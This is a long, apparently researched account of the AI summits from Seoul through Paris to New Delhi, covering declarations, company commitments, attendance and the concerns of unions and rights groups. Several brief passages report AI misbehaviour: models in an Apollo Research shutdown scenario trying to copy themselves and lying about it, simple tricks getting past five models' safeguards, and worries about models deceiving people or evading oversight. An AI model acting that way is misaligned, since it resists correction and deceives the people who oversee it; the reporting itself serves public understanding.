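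Regulators were to get £10 million for skills and tools, while the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for two financial years. The most concrete step on everyday harms was to require every government department to describe its automated tools in the algorithmic transparency record, which Greg Clark had criticised in November for being voluntary and nearly empty. In the same document, officials promoted a data protection bill that would let organisations use software alone to make more of their significant decisions about people, though people could still contest the results.

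Officials also invented a case that shows how concerns about present harms and frontier AI can overlap. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified applicant. The tool discriminates because it relies on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, usually only the accountancy firm would be liable, although it may be unable to find the flaw. Officials used the example to argue that the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models might need binding duties. Rights-focused researchers had made much the same argument to the EU a year earlier. Ministers said they would legislate once they understood the risks better, but they set no date.

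Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening a light-touch approach and said ministers were right to acknowledge that AI was already causing harm in many everyday contexts.

The AI Safety Institute published its first test results shortly before the Seoul summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, its staff tested five unnamed language models and found that none could carry out long, complex tasks without human oversight, a limit that later models have passed. Basic tricks got around all five models' safeguards, and some models gave harmful answers even without them. That month, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that such testing suited companies better than the public, because companies put performance and risks to their reputation ahead of wider social effects. Politico had reported in April that three of the four developers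 that promised the AI Safety Institute pre-release access had not yet provided it.

During the Seoul summit, the UK government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", or research on how AI affects society as a whole. Its examples were deepfakes and cyber attacks, both forms of misuse. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data said he nevertheless saw an opportunity to study work, public services and the power of large companies.

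### The unions' own bill

The open letter's signatories had not proposed a law, but the TUC was already preparing one. It had set up a taskforce in September 2023 and published a draft bill on 18 April 2024, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI*. Two barristers, Allen and Masters, wrote the text, titled *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*.

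Most of the duties in the bill apply when an employer uses AI to make, or help make, a "high-risk" decision, one that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. Hiring and dismissal are obvious examples. The employer would have to:

- assess the system's risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights before using it, and again at least once a year
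- consult workers directly, and consult unions at least a month before starting and every 12 months after that
- keep a register of the systems it uses for such decisions
- explain a damaging decision to the person affected, and have a human reconsider it if asked

Dismissing someone through unfair reliance on such a system would automatically count as unfair dismissal. In a discrimination case, the employer would have to prove that its software did not discriminate, so the worker would not need to find the fault in the software. Employment tribunals would enforce these rights.

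The barristers also gave a defence against discrimination claims to employers that had neither built nor altered a system and had audited it thoroughly before using it. Ms Smith might therefore still lose against a careful accountancy firm, and would need some way to hold the model's developer responsible. She would have been best protected if Parliament had adopted both the TUC's bill, which covered employers, and the government's idea, which covered developers.

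The TUC's advisory committee included techUK, the human resources institute CIPD, the Alan Turing Institute and MPs from several parties, though members did not necessarily endorse the policy. In *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, the law firm Linklaters said the bill could prove influential but noted that it had no government backing.

### The Seoul texts

Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. Both groups issued non-binding statements. The leaders adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), and the ministers adopted the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

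| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Catastrophic risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | No specific danger | Chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight |
| Present harms | Bias, fairness, privacy, deceptive content | Privacy, human rights, digital divides, the environment | Privacy, accountability, energy use, remedies for "adverse impacts" |
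| Participation | Efforts to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate" | A promise to "actively include" a wide range of stakeholders | A role for civil society in defining severe risks, and for developing countries in joint discussions |

Ministers at Seoul described the gravest risks more precisely than governments had at Bletchley, though the word "catastrophic" appears in neither Seoul text. They recognised that a model might give terrorists meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon, and that it might escape oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out, in time for the French summit, thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

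They were vaguer about present harms. Ministers said it was imperative to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including those of current systems. Kamala Harris had used the same phrase in London, and the United States signed the statement, though this doesn't prove the wording came from her. Yet bias, fairness and discrimination appear in neither Seoul text, although governments had mentioned the first two at Bletchley. Ministers also praised automated procedures in welfare and other public services without mentioning the errors Open Rights Group had complained about. In their statement, ministers described employees as people whose burden AI might reduce and who might need new skills.

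The two sides also meant different things by inclusion. The governments mostly meant sharing AI's benefits between rich and poor countries and with vulnerable groups, while the open letter's signatories had wanted to take part themselves. Six South Korean civil-society groups made this distinction the day before the summit, in a statement published by Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, as *인공지능의위험성으로부터시민의안전과인권을보호하기위한 견고한국제규범을마련할것을한국정부와각국정부에촉구한다* (2024). The groups wrote that developing countries and marginalised people should take part in governing AI, "not just as beneficiaries or consumers".

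### The companies' commitments

The Seoul summit's most specific agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, kept the focus on frontier AI. Sixteen companies signed it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. All nine companies from the Bletchley testing agreement signed, and the seven newcomers included Samsung, IBM, the Emirati company G42 and Zhipu, the first Chinese developer to join.

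Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments look for dangers, and in Seoul they also said what they would do if one was found.

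The companies would set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to give priority to research on societal risks and to explain how outsiders, including civil society and the public, took part in assessing risk. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. A company that found its model discriminated against job applicants would have had to hold the model back only if it had chosen to count discrimination as a severe risk.

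Cantwell-Corn considered voluntary rules a form of regulatory capture, calling them "a classic play by powerful industries" to fend off binding ones. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute at the summits, also saw an element of capture, so the complaint came from both the rights and safety traditions. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

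Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with medicines. He said governments gave drug regulators the power to keep products off the market before the evidence was complete, and testing standards developed afterwards. This partly answers the objection that nobody yet knew how to certify a general-purpose model as safe. He added that under a voluntary system companies had "all the leverage", because they could walk away.

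The commitments pleased more than just those who worried about catastrophe. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, welcomed what he saw as a growing focus since Bletchley on "the most pressing concerns", which he said included misinformation, data security and bias. A separate group of 14 companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a forum alongside the summit. The Korea Times (2024) reported that they agreed to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit from AI.

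### Who attended

The British government billed Seoul as one of the largest gatherings of nations, companies and civil society ever held on AI. The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was much shorter than the one for Bletchley. The table leaves out the UK in both years.

| Group on the list | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
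| Companies and related bodies | 40 (33%) | 18 (37%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 19 (39%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |

Three of the nine academic and civil-society bodies were South Korean or Chinese universities and academies, and a fourth was Mila, a Canadian research institute. The rest were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for bias and other flaws. None was a trade union, and only the Ada Lovelace Institute had signed the communiqué at Bletchley. The list may be incomplete, since Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded that "many others" from academia and civil society took part but did not name them.

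Organisers had always planned Seoul as a smaller, mostly virtual meeting, so some drop in attendance was to be expected. In April, a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), found that several important guests from Bletchley had turned down invitations. Mozilla, which had signed the open letter, said it was concentrating on Paris and had no particular reason for missing Seoul.

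Eight of the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement are not on the participants list, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. China is on the list but did not sign. Fewer developing countries therefore attended the Seoul summit than Bletchley, although inclusivity was one of Seoul's themes.

The six South Korean groups supported the idea of an international meeting on AI's risks, but objected that the organisers had not properly disclosed who would take part or how the summit would run. They said that groups critical of their government's AI policy "were not even invited", and feared an "elite club of a few developed countries". They also accused the science ministry of contradicting itself, because it wanted to stop deepfakes but defended an AI bill without penalties by arguing that too much regulation might hold back the industry. British campaigners had made very similar complaints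 about their own government six months earlier.

Davies said the lack of civil-society and union representation had "not necessarily been remedied this time around". Cantwell-Corn thought the main improvement was that the discussion covered more known harms and less speculation. So Seoul partly answered the complaint about which risks governments discussed, at least in general terms, but judging by the list, it did worse than Bletchley on who attended.

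### Why the hosts widened the agenda

None of the published reasons that South Korean officials gave before the summit mentions the criticism of Bletchley. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said leaders would discuss AI's risks "in a balanced manner" with its benefits, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). Critics of Bletchley had asked for attention to more kinds of harm, which is different from attention to benefits.

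The themes also matched ideas Yoon had held since before the open letter. The *Opening Remarks* by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the parallel forum traced the forum's purpose to his June 2023 call in Paris for global digital rules. That September his government issued a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. He then told the Bletchley summit by video that a digital gap was widening economic inequality and that disinformation threatened elections, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023).

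Industrial policy is the other well-supported explanation. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, which opened the leaders' session, Yoon (2024) called innovation a "new growth engine" for the world economy. South Korea is among the largest makers of memory chips, and ministers encouraged the use of low-power AI chips in the part of their statement that covered AI's environmental footprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* described this as part of South Korea's own vision. Even the country's planned safety institute was meant partly to secure leadership in the AI race, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*.

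British officials helped prepare the summit and knew the critics' case well, so the criticism may have made a wider agenda easier for them to accept. The South Korean motives are on record, but this explanation of the British position is a guess.

Widening the agenda also had a drawback. In CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unique. British ministers had defended their narrow scope in 2023 by saying that other forums already covered the rest, and those forums did have innovation and digital divides on their agendas. But work on catastrophic risk continued. Ten countries and the EU agreed that their safety institutes would cooperate as a network, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes of their own.

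### The scientific report and present harms

Ministers in Seoul also noted the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which had come out a few days earlier. Governments had commissioned the report from Bengio at Bletchley. Clifford had told MPs that the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that the countries would nominate experts without large commercial interests. When one MP worried that the findings would be out of date at once, Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would come after six months instead of a year.

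Bengio's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI covered more than the summit's original scope. It divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treated bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. The systemic risks included effects on jobs, the gap between countries in AI development, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The official review of the science thus included the dependence on a few companies that Amba Kak had warned about at Bletchley. It reported that economists disagreed widely about the effect on jobs, and that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, though most agreed that the models of the time were not capable of it.

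The report covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out most of the open letter's examples. The terms governments had set allowed its writers to describe evidence of bias but not to propose a remedy.

The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the same three categories and nearly all the same topics. The February 2026 edition was narrower. It focused on emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and under systemic risks it covered effects on jobs and human autonomy. It still covered fraud and sexual deepfakes as forms of malicious use, but bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration no longer had their own sections.

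## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title, which became the AI Action Summit. They consulted the public beforehand, admitted far more people than Britain had, and made the future of work one of the main subjects. Critics of Bletchley had asked for much of this, but many were still disappointed, and this time the people most worried about catastrophic risk were too.

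### From safety to action

The programme had five themes, whose aims appear in Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*:

- **Public-interest AI:** open infrastructure that would bring social, economic and environmental benefits
- **Future of work:** discussion of how AI could improve productivity and well-being
- **Innovation and culture:** support for businesses, especially in the creative industries
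- **Trust in AI:** ways of building trust, based on scientific consensus about safety and security
- **Global governance:** an effective and inclusive international system

Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the fourth theme. The agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

President Emmanuel Macron had put Anne Bouverot in charge of the preparations. She had a doctorate in AI and had run a French biometrics and facial recognition company. She said in an interview that at the time of Bletchley "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". She said of loss of control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." On 5 February she told French deputies that the aim had been to make the subject "plus concret" (more concrete), with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also described a clear economic objective,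 to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

Bouverot went too far in saying there was no evidence. Two months earlier Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had put several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked them why. This gave the organisers a reason to keep the subject on the agenda, although it did not show that any model was about to escape, since the researchers had designed the scenario to test for this behaviour and the attempts failed. Yoshua Bengio thought the possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed on how likely it was.

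According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity rather than a risk to manage. He advertised France's plentiful electricity to data-centre investors with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, suspected that France was playing down safety to signal that it would not put obligations on companies. His suspicion had some basis, since France had a leading AI developer in Mistral, and both the company and the government had lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. Bouverot could also have sincerely thought that the fears of 2023 were exaggerated, which would have led to the same agenda.

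### What the public asked for

Five organisations ran a consultation in the autumn of 2024 and planned to pass the results to the summit's working groups. The five included the online platform Make.org, the think tank The Future Society and the Conseil national du numérique, France's advisory council on digital policy.

Make.org ran the public consultation. Anyone could go online to answer the question "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public ..." and vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. The report of the same title (2024) records 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502. They grouped proposals with more than 63 per cent of votes in favour into 15 popular ideas, and drew nine controversial ideas from proposals with less than 55 per cent in favour and more than 20 per cent against.

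The most popular idea, with 86 per cent support, was to monitor the spread of AI and better define its role in society. This included keeping AI under human control to prevent abuses and "potential loss of control", which one participant put as "control AI before it controls us". Many participants evidently took the question of human control seriously, but they were also thinking about AI replacing human contact and judgment, so the result was not simply an endorsement of Bletchley's agenda.

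Common global ethics and governance came next with 85 per cent, then protecting democracy with 84 per cent and stronger laws with 81 per cent. Participants were much more divided on using AI to cut the cost of public administration. Axel Dauchez, Make.org's president, said they were fairly open to AI in public services, including medical diagnosis, but most objected to letting it replace human decisions. The open letter's signatories had made a similar complaint about software that fires workers.

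The participants chose to take part, so the percentages cannot be treated as a measure of public opinion. According to the results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, people aged 55 and over cast 53 per cent of the votes but made up 42 per cent of the population. Voters also reacted to proposals of a sentence or so, whereas the People's Panel in London had spent a week hearing evidence. The French method reached about a thousand times as many people, but the organisers could learn less from it about why people held their views.

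The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific bodies. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists the experts' priorities, which included international scientific cooperation on AI risks and a report card showing whether companies had kept their commitments. The table compares findings from both parts of the consultation with the statement governments adopted at the summit.

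| Finding | The summit's statement |
|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Nothing beyond calling for "human-centric" AI |
| Agree on global ethics and governance | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel that were already planned |
| Strengthen the law | No promise of new law |
| Fund research on bias, and protect personal data | No mention of bias, privacy or personal data |
| Prevent job losses and help people who lose their jobs | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work |
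| Limit environmental damage, with mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on energy use, but no standards |
| Publish a report card on companies' commitments | A note that the commitments exist |

The statement covers several of the same subjects as the consultation, but this is weak evidence that the consultation influenced it. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* records that more than 800 people had been meeting in contact groups since the summer, before the public consultation opened in September. Governments therefore had other reasons to discuss work, energy and global governance. The statement left out participants' more demanding requests, such as stronger laws or mandatory standards.

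### A larger summit, and its side events

People from more than 100 countries attended, compared with 28 at Bletchley. The encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit* lists over 1,000 participants, compared with about 150 in 2023. Bouverot told deputies that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come. About 100 other events took place around the world before and during the summit.

Campaigners also had a larger part in the preparations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the working group on governance, reports that the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. For the Bletchley summit, most outside groups had first seen the objectives as a finished list. Creative Commons, which promotes the free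 sharing of creative work, was an official participant at the Paris summit, according to the organisation's *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025).

The attendance totals do not show how many people came from unions. Unions took part in the expert consultation and had a prominent place in a public meeting on 7 February, three days before the summit. The meeting took place at the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), a constitutional assembly that represents unions, employers and associations. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, gave one of the opening speeches.

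The Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne* reproduces much of the meeting. A tax officials' union, translators and others described work that had become less meaningful or less secure after employers brought in automated systems without consulting staff. An official from the data protection authority reminded the audience that existing law protected workers. Critics had found this kind of testimony missing at Bletchley. The organisers presented the meeting as a way of widening the summit, but taking part in it did not give the speakers a place at the Grand Palais.

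The CESE also had a more lasting arrangement for public involvement than any Britain had set up. Citizens chosen by lottery sat on its temporary commission on AI, which helped write a formal opinion on AI in the public interest for the summit. The opinion came out in January and appears in the CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action* (2025). The People's Panel had asked the British government for a lasting public role in AI policy and got no reported reply.

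### The statement

The summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025). It was not binding and, like the earlier texts, covered only civil uses of AI. Governments said AI should be "human rights based", ethical, safe and trustworthy, and listed gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property among the subjects needing more thought. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, which Amba Kak had warned about at Bletchley. The statement did not mention discrimination, although a Green deputy, Sabrina Sebaihi, had raised racist and sexist AI at Bouverot's hearing and asked whether states might act together against it.

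Governments went somewhat further on work than they had in Seoul, where they mainly described employees as people whom AI might help. They planned observatories to anticipate AI's effects on workplaces and training. The statement mentions "social dialogue", the European term for talks between employers, unions and governments, but only as one of the things AI could be used to foster. It gives workers no right to talks before an employer introduces an AI system.

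The environmental section was the most concrete. Ministers at Seoul had already mentioned energy use, but governments now backed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. Companies joined a separate coalition for sustainable AI, which planned common metrics for environmental impact and incentives for more efficient hardware and software.

Governments said almost nothing about catastrophic risk. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only specific danger they then named was the risk to "information integrity", which covers disinformation and fakes. They did not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

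The Paris statement also leaves out two pieces of work that the earlier summits had started. One is the set of thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had planned to agree by the time of the Paris summit. The other is Bengio's first full scientific report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. According to RUSI, discussion of the report took place in a back room.

The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. Seven African countries signed, including Kenya and Nigeria, which had not been on the participants list for Seoul. China also signed; as Ritchie and colleagues point out, it had not signed the Seoul Declaration. The statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but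 it lacked the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI three weeks before the summit. In Paris, Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Fifteen months earlier, Kamala Harris, then vice-president, had argued for a wider definition of safety and for new laws.

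Vance also warned of regulatory capture, saying that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Developers of open models had expressed the same fear at the time of Bletchley. Rights campaigners shared his suspicion of the companies' motives but, unlike Vance, wanted stronger rules that the companies had not helped to write.

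Vance also differed from them on bias. He wanted American AI to be free of ideological bias and feared that governments would use it for censorship. Harris's example had been a man imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Both could say they opposed bias in AI, but they would have wanted regulators to do quite different things.

Vance's speech makes the American refusal unsurprising, although he did not use it to object to the text line by line. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text does not mention existential risk but has a good deal about the other two. American pressure was not necessarily the reason for the omission, because the French organisers had shown little interest in existential risk anyway.

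A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The text supports both criticisms, as it endorses several international initiatives without specifying which should lead and omits the security risks that Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley. Refusing to sign also spared British ministers a public disagreement with the new American administration, though that was not necessarily why they refused.

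### Current AI

The summit's most substantial new institution was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. Bouverot had told deputies that it would support databases and open-source tools. She expected it to develop public datasets for languages that existing models handle poorly, train people and help build smaller models outside the few countries that dominate the field. She cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what such data could do. AlphaFold depended on a public database that biologists had filled over decades.

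Partner governments were to provide half of Current AI's money, and companies and philanthropies a quarter each. The chair of the deputies' committee gave the target as €2.5 billion over five years. Current AI started with about $400 million, less than a fifth of that, so most of the money would have to come from later donors.

If the foundation raised the rest, it would have far more money than Britain's AI Safety Institute had started with. It would also address part of the problem that Kak had described at Bletchley, because public datasets give small developers something that only large companies could otherwise afford. But small developers would still have to rent chips and computing power from those companies. The foundation also wasn't designed to protect people from AI systems already in use, so a jobseeker rejected by a biased model could not take a complaint to it.

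### Opposite complaints

In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He predicted that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would be comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, security risks and economic disruption. The security risks included terrorists' use of AI to make weapons, as well as models that deceive people and pursue their own goals.

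Amodei had a commercial interest in parts of this agenda. He supported controls on the supply of advanced chips, which would slow Chinese competitors as well as authoritarian governments. But he also asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators test models, which would have burdened Anthropic too.

Others concerned with safety were harsher. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, said before the summit that France seemed to be turning it into "a French industry fair". CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI wanted more companies, particularly Chinese ones, to join the Seoul commitments, and someone to check whether the signatories kept them. Bouverot thought there were already plenty of commitments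 and preferred to make them fit together.

Rights and environmental groups found the summit too friendly to business. More than 100 organisations issued a joint appeal beforehand. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* summarises the appeal as five demands: phase out fossil fuels, keep computing within limits, ensure responsible supply chains, let people take part on equal terms, and make AI more transparent. Governments addressed sustainability in general but set no limit on computing.

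Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The IEEE Computer Society reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk is missing out". Euronews (2025) compared the event to a technology fair, and Schoemaker wrote in *Where Are All The People?* that many observers saw it as a trade fair for the city's AI ambitions. Attendees told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* of a tension between governments' talk of the public interest and the direction in which AI was developing.

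Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, were unimpressed by the billion-dollar promises and the presence of the large technology companies, but they credited the summit with bringing the sustainability of AI into international politics, where they thought it would stay. eTrade for all published a more favourable assessment, which said that Paris had corrected Bletchley's focus on risk and moved the debate towards innovation, development and the public good. That is a fair description of the change in subject, but it is a weaker defence against the rights groups, because they had asked for protection from harm as well as a share of the benefits.

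Both complaints were about a summit that required very little of AI companies, although one side wanted more discussion of catastrophe and the other had long wanted less. RUSI noted that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", even though it required no speculation. This is evidence against the idea that present harms were neglected at Bletchley only because extreme risks took up the time. Extreme risks were largely off the agenda in Paris, and governments still agreed to no new protection against biased or unfair decisions.

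### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

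In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Yet when ministers launched the institute at Bletchley, their plans for it included bias, discrimination and privacy, and its researchers demonstrated a chatbot's class bias to delegates. Kyle and Hogarth may have been right that most of the staff's time already went on security, in which case the practical change was small. But the government had now publicly ruled out a subject it had used in 2023 to answer its critics.

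Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) likened this to Vance's call not to be risk-averse. The government did not define "bias", but pairing it with freedom of speech is also closer to Vance's use of the word than to Harris's. In the same announcement, officials publicised an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute therefore tested the models of a company that the government wanted as a partner, which is a reason to protect the institute's independence by law.

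Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute criticised the turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, and warned that using frontier models in national security could create security risks because they were vulnerable to cyber attack.

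The government still considered loss of control a risk. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited Bengio's report and said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The government also continued to address some present harms, as people were already using AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse. Ministers kept the harms they could treat as crime or as threats to national security, but left out discrimination, which often comes from a lawful system that an employer or a public body has chosen to use.

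## From New Delhi to the end of 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. Ministers put economic development and access to AI first, and far more people and governments took part than at any earlier summit. Rights groups still complained about surveillance and corporate influence. In the autumn, governments returned to the subject of severe risks, mostly at meetings outside the summit series.

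### Development first

The New Delhi summit was the first of the summits to take place in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The official meeting took place on 18 and 19 February. In the preamble to their joint declaration, governments wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*).

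The New Delhi summit's themes were people, planet and progress. India had "widened the lens" from frontier risks to growth, social inclusion and sustainability, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The article overstates the change by counting Paris among the earlier meetings that had emphasised frontier risks, since France had already moved the series away from them a year before.

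There is a reasonable case for India's order of priorities. A country with little computing power, few trained specialists and hardly any data in its own languages gets few of AI's benefits and has no say in how foreign companies build the systems its people use. A summit about the dangers of models that only a handful of companies can make offers such a country little. But wider access to AI systems doesn't protect people from them. A family that loses its food ration because welfare software makes a mistake needs a way to appeal, which cheaper computing power does not provide.

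Greater Kashmir lists the declaration's seven pillars, which the organisers called "chakras":

- a wider distribution of AI resources
- growth that also serves social ends
- "secure and trusted AI"
- the use of AI in science
- social empowerment through access to AI
- people's skills and training
- systems that are resilient, efficient and innovative

When the summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two organisations (Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). More joined later, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives the total as 91.

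*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration along with China and the EU. The principles were voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and the text stressed respect for national sovereignty, so a government could sign without changing any of its policies.

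The table compares the New Delhi text with the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a much smaller group of governments and companies agreed to that November.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | 28 countries and the EU | 91 countries and organisations | Six countries and ten companies on the first day |
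| Catastrophic risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | No pillar of its own; the nearest is "secure and trusted AI" | Cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Present harms | Bias, fairness, privacy, deceptive content | No pillar of their own; the nearest concern access and skills | None by name |
| Participation | Efforts to involve a broad range of partners | Stress on "multistakeholder engagement" | Roles for governments, researchers and developers |

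Catastrophic risk and present harms both lost prominence in New Delhi, as they had in Paris. Bletchley's critics had wanted governments to talk about biased and unfair systems, but the organisers of the later summits talked mostly about growth.

Work on severe risks continued elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio's second full scientific report came out the same month and concentrated on frontier AI. The national testing institutes kept the network they had agreed in Seoul to form, although they too had dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

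The company promises that Vaishnaw advertised were about money. He called the summit a "grand success" and put investment commitments for infrastructure at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Earlier summits had at least produced promises about testing and risk thresholds. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay written for the New Delhi summit, criticised those too, arguing that they covered "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and dealt much less with labour, competition and children's safety.

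### Who had a say in New Delhi

The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, about 4,000 times as many as attended Bletchley. Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo give the figure in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Okolo had signed the civil-society communiqué at Bletchley. She and Alanoca credit India with a less Western agenda and with promoting "middle powers" as an alternative to American and Chinese dominance. They also report criticism of corporate capture and of the "physical exclusion of civil society".

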